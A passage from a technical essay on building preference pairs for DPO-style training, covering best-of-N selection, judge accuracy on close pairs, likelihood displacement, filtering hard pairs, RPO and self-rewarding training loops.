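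The case for using the extremes is that their labels are more likely to be right. Suppose the judge estimates, to within $\epsilon$, the probability that people prefer one response to another. Pace and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the label on the selected pair is correct with a probability of at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, that is at least 80%.

A large enough set of samples contains a pair that people would almost always label the same way. If the judge's estimates are never off by more than $\epsilon$, it gives that pair a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$. The pair it selects has an estimate at least as high, so its true probability is at least about $1 - 2\epsilon$. The weak point is the assumption that this error bound holds for every pair, because a search through 64 responses is likely to find the few that the judge badly misjudges.

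### What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs

Pukdee and colleagues worked out mathematically how N affects what a reward model learns. They assume that every response has a true quality and that the judge always finds the best of N. For a response $y$, let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's responses that are no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the share that are strictly worse. The chance that $y$ is the best of N is then

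$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The first term is the chance that all N samples are no better than $y$. Subtracting the chance that all of them are worse leaves the chance that $y$ is the best of the N samples.

The next step is to choose the rejected response. The formula is simplest if it is a separate random draw from the model, made without looking at the N candidates. The reward model that best fits an unlimited number of such pairs is

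$$r(y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{model}}(y)} + c$$

where $P_{\text{model}}(y)$ is the model's ordinary probability of writing $y$ and $c$ depends only on the prompt. A response has a high learned reward if it appears much more often among the winners than among ordinary samples.

Suppose a model gives one of five responses to a prompt, each with 20% probability. Response A is the best and E is the worst. The learned rewards below omit the constant $c$.

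| Response | Chance of being the best of 2 | Chance of being the best of 16 | Learned reward, N = 2 | Learned reward, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 97.2% | 0.59 | 1.58 |
| B | 28% | 2.8% | 0.34 | −1.97 |
| C | 20% | 0.03% | 0.00 | −6.57 |
| D | 12% | under 0.01% | −0.51 | −13.05 |
| E | 4% | under 0.01% | −1.61 | −24.14 |

The reward model ranks the five responses correctly in both cases. But the sizes of the rewards depend on N and on how often the model generates each response, not on how much better one response is than another. The table would be the same whether A were slightly or vastly better than B.

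The gap in learned reward between two responses, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin, grows roughly in proportion to N:

$$r(y) - r(y') \approx N \log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

Between A and B, $F$ falls from 1 to 0.8, so each extra sample adds about 0.22 to the margin, which grows from 0.25 at N = 2 to 3.55 at N = 16. A wide margin makes the correct order easier to learn because a small error in the estimated rewards will not reverse it.

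The drawback is that the data covers fewer different comparisons as N grows. With N = 2, 52% of the pairs in this example include response A, and 8% compare C with D. With N = 16, about 98% include A, and only one pair in 14,000 compares C with D. The reward model would probably learn almost nothing from a real dataset about whether C or D is better. In general, coverage of the possible comparisons can shrink exponentially with N, while the margins grow only linearly.

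These formulas do not hold exactly for best-versus-random or best-versus-worst, where both responses come from the same N candidates. The chosen response is always better than the rejected one, so an unrestricted reward model could keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between their scores, and there is no finite best solution. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the practical rules approach the formulas as N grows. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ for best-versus-random and exponentially for best-versus-worst.

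### How many samples to draw

The theory predicts that a large N helps when there are few pairs, because each pair is more informative, and that a small N does just as well when there are many. Experiments with artificial data matched this prediction. With at least 8,192 pairs, N = 2 did as well as or better than larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

The team also tested this on UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from Llama 3.1 8B. An existing reward model served as the true measure of quality, and the new reward model had to reproduce its rankings. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The first requires 32,768 responses and the second 16,384, half as many. Unlike in the artificial experiment, a small N never overtook a large one. Best-versus-worst did better than best-versus-random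 when there were few pairs, and about equally well when there were many.

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are plentiful. The advice about scarce labels depends on what counts as a label. Finding the best of N responses with a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, not at most $\log_2 N$ as they write, which is the number of rounds. With 16 responses, there are 4 rounds and 15 comparisons. Finding the winners for 2,048 prompts would take 30,720 comparisons, compared with 8,192 for the dataset with N = 2. A large N saves labelling work only if a person can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as may be possible with images.

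These experiments measure the accuracy of reward models, not the quality of policies trained with them or with DPO. The existing reward model also set the standard for both training and testing, so its judgments were correct by definition. Xiao and colleagues trained their policies using one judge and evaluated them on AlpacaEval using another. A larger N may have produced more responses that their reward model overrated, which could help explain why their policies got worse while Pukdee and colleagues' reward models did not.

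### Why responses of middling quality matter

The margin formula also shows why mediocre responses can be useful. Suppose 10% of a model's responses to a prompt are harmful, and a certain acceptable response is better than 20% of all the responses. Each extra sample then adds $\log(0.2/0.1)$, or about 0.69, to the margin between that response and the best harmful one. If the model wrote more responses that were flawed but harmless, so that the acceptable response was better than 60%, each extra sample would add $\log(0.6/0.1)$, or about 1.79. The mediocre responses widen the margin even in pairs that do not include them, because they increase the share of responses that the acceptable one is better than.

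Pukdee and colleagues tested this by making responses in a given score range more or less common, then drawing four responses at a time and pairing the best with one of the other three at random. For safety, more low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy, and more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. For GSM8K maths problems, more high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy, while fewer mid-scoring ones raised it. For general requests, accuracy improved when responses in the middle and upper range were less concentrated.

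What counts as middling depends on the comparisons the reward model has to make, which explains why the maths result seems to contradict the idea. The model's solutions clustered around a score of 25. In the test pairs, correct solutions also averaged about 25 and incorrect ones about 15. The useful solutions in between were worse than the model's typical output, so making typical solutions rarer left more room for them. Pukdee and colleagues regard all three results as support for their predictions, though they call part of the evidence for general requests weaker.

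This suggests that when a developer samples a strong model, the most useful rejected responses are often its plausible failures. These failures become rarer as the model improves, and a rule that always rejects the worst response may miss them.

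## Pairs of nearly equal quality: labelling errors and training damage

A plausible failure is useful as a rejected response only if the judge recognises it as a failure and the policy can learn what is wrong with it. Both get harder as the two responses get closer in quality. Nvidia called its same-model pairs "challenging", but a pair can be hard in at least three senses:

- The judge cannot reliably tell which response is better, so the label may be wrong.
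- The policy ranks the pair wrongly, and training has trouble reversing the order.
- The prompt is beyond the model, so even its best response is poor.

Repeated sampling of a strong model mainly produces pairs that are hard to judge, and only if the developer picks responses with similar scores. It can also produce pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. If the policy wrote both responses, both are fairly probable under it, and the better one may be less probable than the other. Sampling does not make the prompts harder. When a maths problem is too hard for the model, all the samples fail and there is no correct solution to choose. If the prompt is an essay topic the model can't handle, both essays are poor, and Nvidia's filter on chosen responses would probably remove the pair.

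### Labelling close pairs

In RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, the two responses in each pair are difficult to tell apart. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, Nvidia's language-model judge picked the better response in 54% of these pairs, and Nvidia's reward model in 87%. For every 100 pairs, the judge therefore gives 8 more correct labels than wrong ones, and the reward model gives 74 more.

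This surplus matters because wrong labels offset correct ones. At the start of DPO every margin is 0, so a wrong label pushes the policy just as hard as a correct one, but in the wrong direction. If the errors are random, most of these pushes cancel, and the developer would need about nine times as many pairs from the weaker judge to get the same net push.

Other language models scored higher than 54% on Chat-Hard in 2024. The same report gives 75.4% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo and 80.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nvidia's early labels may have been more accurate than the 54% suggests, because the team kept only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict whichever response came first. Nvidia credits its reward model's success partly to its design, in which the model rates each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia found this better at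 capturing small differences than training a model only on which response won.

Judges have since improved a great deal on some kinds of close pair. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges. Their tests included JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled by objective correctness, and MT-Bench, which they used to compare the judges' verdicts with those of human experts. The last column below gives the surplus of correct over wrong labels on JudgeBench, counting any verdict that isn't correct as wrong.

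| Judge | Released | Agreement on MT-Bench | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Surplus per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 83.3% | 85.4% | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 93 |

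On JudgeBench the best judges of 2026 make about a tenth as many errors as GPT-4o, while on MT-Bench they have gained less than 2 points. This is probably because pairs can be close in two ways. Two solutions can look equally convincing although one is wrong, and a better judge will find the mistake. Two answers can also be about equally good, in which case people disagree and a better judge has little to find. A stronger judge therefore makes same-model pairs much more usable for maths and programming, but probably not for near ties in style or helpfulness.

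Such ties are common between strong models. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on real scientific requests to AI agents, 39.1% of the 534 comparisons between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ended in a tie. A developer who forced the judge to pick a winner in each tie would get many arbitrary labels.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this problem directly. It includes questions with several equally valid answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A judge that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would do badly, and training on its preferences would push the policy to say "red" for no good reason.

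In most of RewardBench 2, the judge must instead pick the one good response among four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in the original results, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. The weakest area was precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, where the same model scored 66.3% and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. A short program can check many of these instructions in place of a judge.

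The type of judge also matters. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) evaluated a judge that compares embeddings instead of writing out a verdict. It did no better than chance, scoring 47.5% on JudgeBench and 50.8% on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences in content. A language-model judge and a reward model of the same size both scored far higher.

The surplus calculation is too optimistic if a judge's errors are all in the same direction, because collecting more labels from that judge does not cancel them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect and found them right 96.5% of the time on average. But on items where the judges almost all agreed, some judges erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones.

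### How DPO can make both responses less probable

Training on a close pair can harm the model even when the label is correct. When Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 with DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell consistently while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen responses were good. When scores improved on one test, such as MT-Bench, they also usually declined on another, such as MMLU.

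The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training can reduce it even while the chosen response's probability falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability can go to responses much worse than the chosen one.

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, and also has a vector for each token. It scores each possible next token by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities. Suppose there are three possible answers, each with a vector of two numbers, one for how strongly it expresses disagreement and one for how plain it is. The pair has "No" as chosen and "Never" as rejected.

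DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which here is $(2,1) - (3,0) = (-1,1)$. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, but "Never" does so more strongly, so the update moves the model towards plain answers and away from disagreement. One full step in that direction has these effects:

| Answer | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
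|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86% |

"No" was 17 times as probable as "Never" before the step and about 126 times as probable afterwards, so the loss fell. But the model now mostly answers "Yes". The example keeps the tokens' vectors fixed, whereas in real training they change too, which can offset some of the effect.

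Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless, as when Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" and the probability moved mostly to other spellings of "yes".

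For longer responses, the team derived a measure of how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The first term measures how much the two sums overlap, and the second subtracts the chosen response's overlap with itself. The team sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. Chosen responses gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost more of it as the scores rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect, so two responses can look quite different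 and still be risky to pair.

### A safety experiment with same-model pairs

The experiment most relevant to repeated sampling is by Razin and colleagues. They used Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which had both already had some safety training, and drew two responses from each model to each prompt in a set of unsafe requests. They labelled refusals as better than compliant answers, and used a reward model to pick the better response when both refused or both complied. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

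The training was meant to raise the models' refusal rates but lowered them. On the training prompts, Gemma's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on other prompts. Wrong labels cannot explain this, because the results were similar when the team chose at random between two responses of the same type. Whichever refusal was preferred, DPO lowered the probability of a similar one, and some of that probability went to harmful answers.

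In *More is Less*, by contrast, pairs written entirely by the policy gave the safest models. A reward model picked the best and worst of several responses in that experiment, whereas most pairs here contrasted one refusal with another. Same-model pairs can evidently improve safety or damage it, depending on how different the two responses are.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models also avoided the damage, which is a reason to use cross-model pairs when the policy's own samples are nearly all alike.

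These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and a task with two clearly opposite kinds of answer. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless in that setting. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, for example, training on even the closest pairs improved the model.

### Pairs that the policy cannot learn

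Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied pairs that the policy keeps ranking wrongly. They first recorded when a model learned each of 300 test pairs, meaning the step after which the pair's margin stayed above 0.4. Each model learned the pairs in nearly the same order across ten runs with different training data, which suggests that some pairs really are harder than others.

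Tracking every training step takes a lot of compute, so the team also developed a measure that needs less. They split the dataset in half, ran DPO on each half, and measured each model's loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. A high loss means that models trained on other pairs rank this one wrongly, or only barely correctly. For each of four models, this measure had a correlation of about 0.93 with the one based on tracking every step.

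The team then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They compared three arrangements: all pairs in random order, all pairs from easiest to hardest, and only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. For every model and on both datasets, performance dropped when training reached the difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on them lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Leaving out the difficult pairs produced most of the benefit, and the order hardly mattered.

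Gao and colleagues argue that labelling errors are not the main cause, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. That result rules out the possibility that most of those labels are wrong, but not that they are close to random. If half the labels are wrong, reversing all of them still leaves half wrong. The team also ran the test on the cleaner dataset, where errors were less likely. The damage from difficult pairs was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain errors.

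In a separate check, correcting the labels in UltraFeedback with a reward model helped far less than dropping the harder half of the pairs, which further supports their argument. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the length-controlled figure before the plain one.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15.1% / 12.5% | 18.2% / 15.5% |
| All pairs, labels corrected | 15.4% / 13.1% | 19.1% / 15.9% |
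| Easiest half | 27.1% / 28.9% | 24.9% / 25.3% |

Some of the improvement may have other causes. The first-row scores come from earlier work by Meng and colleagues, so the training settings may have differed. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method favours longer responses, which inflates the plain win rates.

The point at which pairs become too difficult depends on the model. With Qwen2.5 models on the smaller dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model performed best after training on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model after the easiest 81%. A 7-billion-parameter model also did better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from the 3-billion-parameter model. These results fit the idea that difficult pairs exceed a model's ability, and a model of Nemotron-4's size might be able to use nearly all of them. But that extrapolates far beyond 14 billion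 parameters, and the UltraFeedback pairs came from different models rather than from repeated samples of one.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum gap between the two scores. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) did this for a Polish language model in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, scoring responses from 0 to 10 and dropping pairs less than 2 points apart. A minimum gap, which was also used for LLM-jp-4, removes many of the pairs that the judge is likely to mislabel, but it can be wasteful. If one model's scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, a 2-point minimum discards 84% of random pairs when the standard deviation is 1 point and 52% when it is 2 points.

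A minimum score gap also removes the fine distinctions that Nvidia hoped to teach. It only partly protects against displacement, because a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem may get very different scores even when they differ in only one step.

Another option is to add a supervised loss on the chosen response, as Nvidia did:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{DPO}} - w \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

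The extra supervised term raises the probability of the chosen response whatever happens to the rejected one. Nvidia tried weights $w$ between 0.00001 and 0.001. These are small, but so was Nvidia's $\beta$. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a strength of $\beta/2$, or 0.0005 when $\beta = 0.001$. If both terms sum log-probabilities over all tokens, the supervised term is between 2% and 200% as strong.

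The supervised term also trains the policy to imitate mediocre chosen responses, which is why Nvidia uses a quality filter. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but removing pairs with similar responses raised the refusal rate more.

**DPO-Positive**, which Ociepa and colleagues used for Bielik, penalises the policy only when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference policy. With $s(y)$ again for a response's log-ratio, they give the loss as

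$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -s(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.05 and $\lambda$ to 2.5. Suppose the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The penalty is 0, the margin is 0.25 and the loss is 0.576, as in ordinary DPO. If the log-ratios are −1 and −6, the margin is still 0.25 and ordinary DPO gives the same loss, but DPO-Positive subtracts 2.5 from the margin, which raises the loss to 2.35. Making the chosen response more probable again can quickly reduce this loss.

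DPO-Positive protects the chosen response but makes the policy less free to move away from it. In a same-model pair, the chosen response may be one decent sample among many, and a better policy might well produce it less often. Ociepa and colleagues adopted DPO-Positive after trying DPO and several other methods. They note that it helps most when the two responses differ by only a few edits, although Razin and colleagues' results suggest that edit distance poorly predicts where displacement will occur.

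### Fitting the size of the gap

Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), the loss Nvidia used for the last three passes of Nemotron-4, deals with close pairs in another way. DPO always tries to widen the margin, whether the rejected response is terrible or almost as good as the chosen one. Nvidia blamed this for overfitting and for making the model "unlearn" good responses that happened to be rejected. RPO instead gives each pair a target. If $a$ is the policy's margin and $b$ is the gap between the reward model's scores, multiplied by a constant $\eta$, the loss is

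$$L = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

$$a = \beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)], \qquad b = \eta\,[r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)]$$

where $r^*$ is the reward model's score. Nvidia set $\eta$ to 1. The loss is 0 when $a = b$ and grows when the margin is either too small or too large. Each update changes the margin in proportion to $\sigma(b) - \sigma(a)$, while for DPO the corresponding factor is $1 - \sigma(a)$. As Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, point out, DPO is the special case in which the target is infinite.

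The table compares the push on the margin for a pair with nearly equal responses and for a pair with a clear winner. A negative number means training reduces the margin.

| Current margin | DPO, any pair | RPO, reward gap of 0.2 | RPO, reward gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0 |

RPO also limits the harm from wrong labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.16 means people would prefer the chosen response 54% of the time. A label that uncertain justifies only a small margin, and RPO uses that margin as its training target.

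RPO depends on the reward model accurately estimating the size of the gap between two responses, not just their order. If the estimate is too large, the policy will learn the exaggerated difference. RPO also does not rule out likelihood displacement, because $a$ still depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

Nemotron-4's scores do not isolate the effect of RPO, but Sun and colleagues, also at Nvidia, later compared the losses under equal conditions. They started from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and built best-versus-random pairs for 120,000 prompts. They used Nemotron-4's reward model both to judge responses for these pairs and to compare the trained models' responses with those of the starting model.

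With the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO won 70.5% of these comparisons and RPO 69.1%, a difference within the margin of error. With the 70-billion-parameter model, which the team trained only once per method, DPO won 81.7% and RPO 78.7%. So the new loss alone probably does not explain the jump in Nemotron-4's scores.

The comparison leaves out some situations in which RPO should help most. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so there were no labelling errors by its standard, and the team did not test close pairs separately. Even if RPO helps with close pairs, the table suggests that this is largely because the model learns little from them. At the start of training, a pair with a reward gap of 0.2 has only a tenth of the influence it would have in DPO. With this loss, the same-model pairs that contribute most are those in which one of the strong model's responses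 is clearly better than the other.

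## Repeating the cycle: where the gains come from and why they shrink

After preference training makes a model's better responses more common, the developer can sample the new model and train again. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates several responses to each prompt, a judge labels pairs of them, and training on those pairs produces the next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$. The current policy is usually also the reference policy for that round.

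In theory, several rounds do nothing that one longer round could not. Suppose the judge gives every response a fixed reward $r$, and each round reaches the best possible policy for that reward. Each round then multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After $T$ rounds,

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

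Three rounds with $\beta = 0.3$ would therefore end at the same policy as one round with $\beta = 0.1$.

In practice, a policy can learn only from the responses in its training data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that DPO gives no training signal for a response that never appears in a pair. The starting policy may almost never write the kind of response that a third-round policy writes often, so the developer has to sample again for the judge to compare such responses. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 with three passes of RPO, apparently on the same pairs, and most of the IFEval gain came in the first pass.

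### What enters the loop from outside

A loop can correct a mistake only if something in it can recognise the mistake. Loops therefore differ mainly in what new information each round brings in:

- **Fresh human judgements** bring in the most. Meta and Anthropic collected new comparisons on their latest models, so people could notice faults that earlier models did not have. Complaints from users can serve a similar purpose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used responses that had dissatisfied real users as the rejected ones.
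- **An answer checker** brings in the truth about each answer, but only for tasks such as maths and programming. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a loop of this kind that generates new responses throughout training.
- **A fixed reward model** brings in no new information after the first round, although it does score new responses. *AIPO* (2024) describes a typical case, Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, in which a small reward model ranks several responses to each prompt and DPO trains on the top and bottom ones.
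- **The model's own judgement** brings in nothing from outside, but the judge can change along with the policy.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues built the best-known loop of the last kind in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They argued that a frozen reward model limits how far the policy can improve, and that a model that judges its own responses might get better at both responding and judging.

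The team started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 conversations written by people and 1,630 examples of judging responses. To make the judging examples, they had a fine-tuned model write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each response, then kept the evaluations whose ranking agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and scored each one three times. The team averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and discarded ties. This gave 3,964 pairs in the first round of DPO and 6,942 in the second.

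The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.9% after fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the first-round model beat the fine-tuned model 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7% of the time. The second-round model beat the first-round model 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5% of the time. These gains hardly shrink, but the second round also used 75% more preference pairs, and the plain win rate does not correct for longer answers. Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to level off in realistic settings.

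Despite its name, the loop also relied on other models. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when training should stop.

Researchers disagree about whether the judge improves. Yuan and colleagues report that it does, even though the DPO pairs contain no examples of judging. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge in this method as static because training targets only the responses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) makes the related criticism that if the judge stops improving, so does its feedback. It describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the results.

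### How a model can learn from its own responses

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 20% of the time. If it can also identify correct solutions, training it on the ones it selects can raise that rate without anyone supplying a correct solution. The improvement from selection is called the **generation-verification gap**, which is the average quality of the responses a model selects minus the average quality of those it generates.

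The gap is easy to calculate for two samples. Let $p$ be the chance that a response is correct, and $q$ the chance that the judge picks the correct one when exactly one of the two is correct. The chosen response is correct with probability $p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$, so the gap is

$$\text{gap} = p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$, the chosen response is correct 29.6% of the time, a gain of 9.6 points. If the judge guesses, $q$ is 0.5 and there is no gain. If it picks wrong answers over correct ones more often than not, selection lowers accuracy. The gain also shrinks toward zero when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, however good the judge is.

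A judge's accuracy can fall as the model improves, even if the judge does not change. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 60% are obviously wrong and 20% are wrong but plausible. The judge always rejects an obvious mistake but picks at random between a correct answer and a plausible mistake. At the start, it picks the correct answer in 87.5% of the pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer. Once training has removed all the obvious mistakes, half the remaining answers are correct and half are plausible mistakes. The judge now picks at random in every pair of a correct and a wrong answer, so its accuracy falls to 50% and the model's share of correct answers stops rising.

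This account assumes that the model judges better than chance, and that training on selected responses also improves its answers to new prompts. Garg and colleagues tested how well eight small instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, judge the pairs in RewardBench. When the models used Yuan and colleagues' five-point scale, their average accuracy ranged from 17% to 50%. Accuracy fell below chance mostly because the models often gave both responses the same score. Yuan and colleagues discarded tied pairs, so ties reduced the number of pairs but didn't add wrong labels.

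Garg and colleagues then asked each model whether a response was suitable, and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. This finer scale raised the averages to between 60% and 78%, so the models could judge much better than the scores they gave out of 5 suggested. Accuracy on maths still ranged from 46% for Qwen2.5 3B to 98% for Llama 3.2 3B, so a self-judging loop might work for one model and fail for another of the same size.

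Poor judging may also explain why Yuan and colleagues' model did not improve on mathematics or logical reasoning, though it improved on most kinds of request. They concluded that the method mainly helps a model use the knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as weak at maths, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution.

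### Sharpening what the model already believes

Another account of self-improvement, called sharpening, needs no separate skill of judging. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, so the model prefers whatever it was already likely to write. With this reward, the formula for the best policy becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\,\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

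With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a model gives three different answers to a question:

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 98.3% |
| B | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| C | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

If A is correct, accuracy nearly doubles in three rounds, although the model has learned nothing about the question. If B is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to under 2%. Sharpening therefore helps only where the model's most probable answer is usually right. Selecting with a capable judge is more powerful because it can turn a correct answer that the model initially gives 20% of the time into its usual answer.

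The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature, except that it applies to whole responses rather than single tokens. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one therefore gives much of the benefit without training, but training gives it from a single sample.

Log-probability is a poor measure of quality for long answers because it is a sum over tokens, so a longer response usually scores lower even when it is better. Having the model write out a verdict, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, avoids this problem. But both methods depend on the model's existing knowledge, so confident errors can survive every round.

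### Why useful pairs run out

The gains shrink even with a perfect judge, because a loop that learns from correct and incorrect answers needs at least one of each among its samples for a problem. With eight samples, the formula given earlier for problems with a known answer puts the chance of this at 99% if the model succeeds half the time, but only 15% if it succeeds 2% or 98% of the time.

The next table shows one prompt over five rounds, assuming the model starts with a 1% chance of a correct answer and each round multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by five.

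| Rounds completed | Correct answers | Gain in the last round | Chance of a usable pair from 8 new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | 7.7% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 3.8 points | 32.6% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 15.4 points | 83.5% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 35.6 points | 98.9% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 30.5 points | 69.2% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10.6 points | 22.1% |

The gains first grow and then shrink. The real curve would probably be flatter at both ends, because the calculation assumes an equally strong push in every round, even when few samples form a usable pair. A benchmark averages over many prompts at different points on this curve. If most prompts start near the middle, the largest gain comes in the first round. By later rounds, many of the remaining prompts are ones the model either already solves or almost never solves.

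More samples help with the hard prompts only up to a point. If each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, eight samples will include a correct answer for about 1 prompt in 1,250. A stronger model or a person may have to supply answers for the rest.

The model also learns less from the usable pairs as it improves. Kim and colleagues prove that one DPO update raises a response's probability if its win rate is higher than the policy currently implies, and that the change is proportional to the difference. At the start of each round, the policy implies a 50% win rate for every response because it equals the reference policy.

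Suppose a perfect judge compares a correct answer with random samples from the policy, and tosses a coin when both are correct. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the correct answer wins $1 - p/2$ of its comparisons. When the policy is right 20% of the time, the correct answer wins 90%, which is 40 points above the 50% the policy implies. When the policy is right 90% of the time, the correct answer wins 55%, only 5 points above. The proof covers a single update and leaves out how training on one response changes the probabilities of similar ones, but it shows why a better policy gets a weaker training signal from its own samples, since fewer of them are bad responses that a good one can beat.

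### Chosen and rejected responses grow alike

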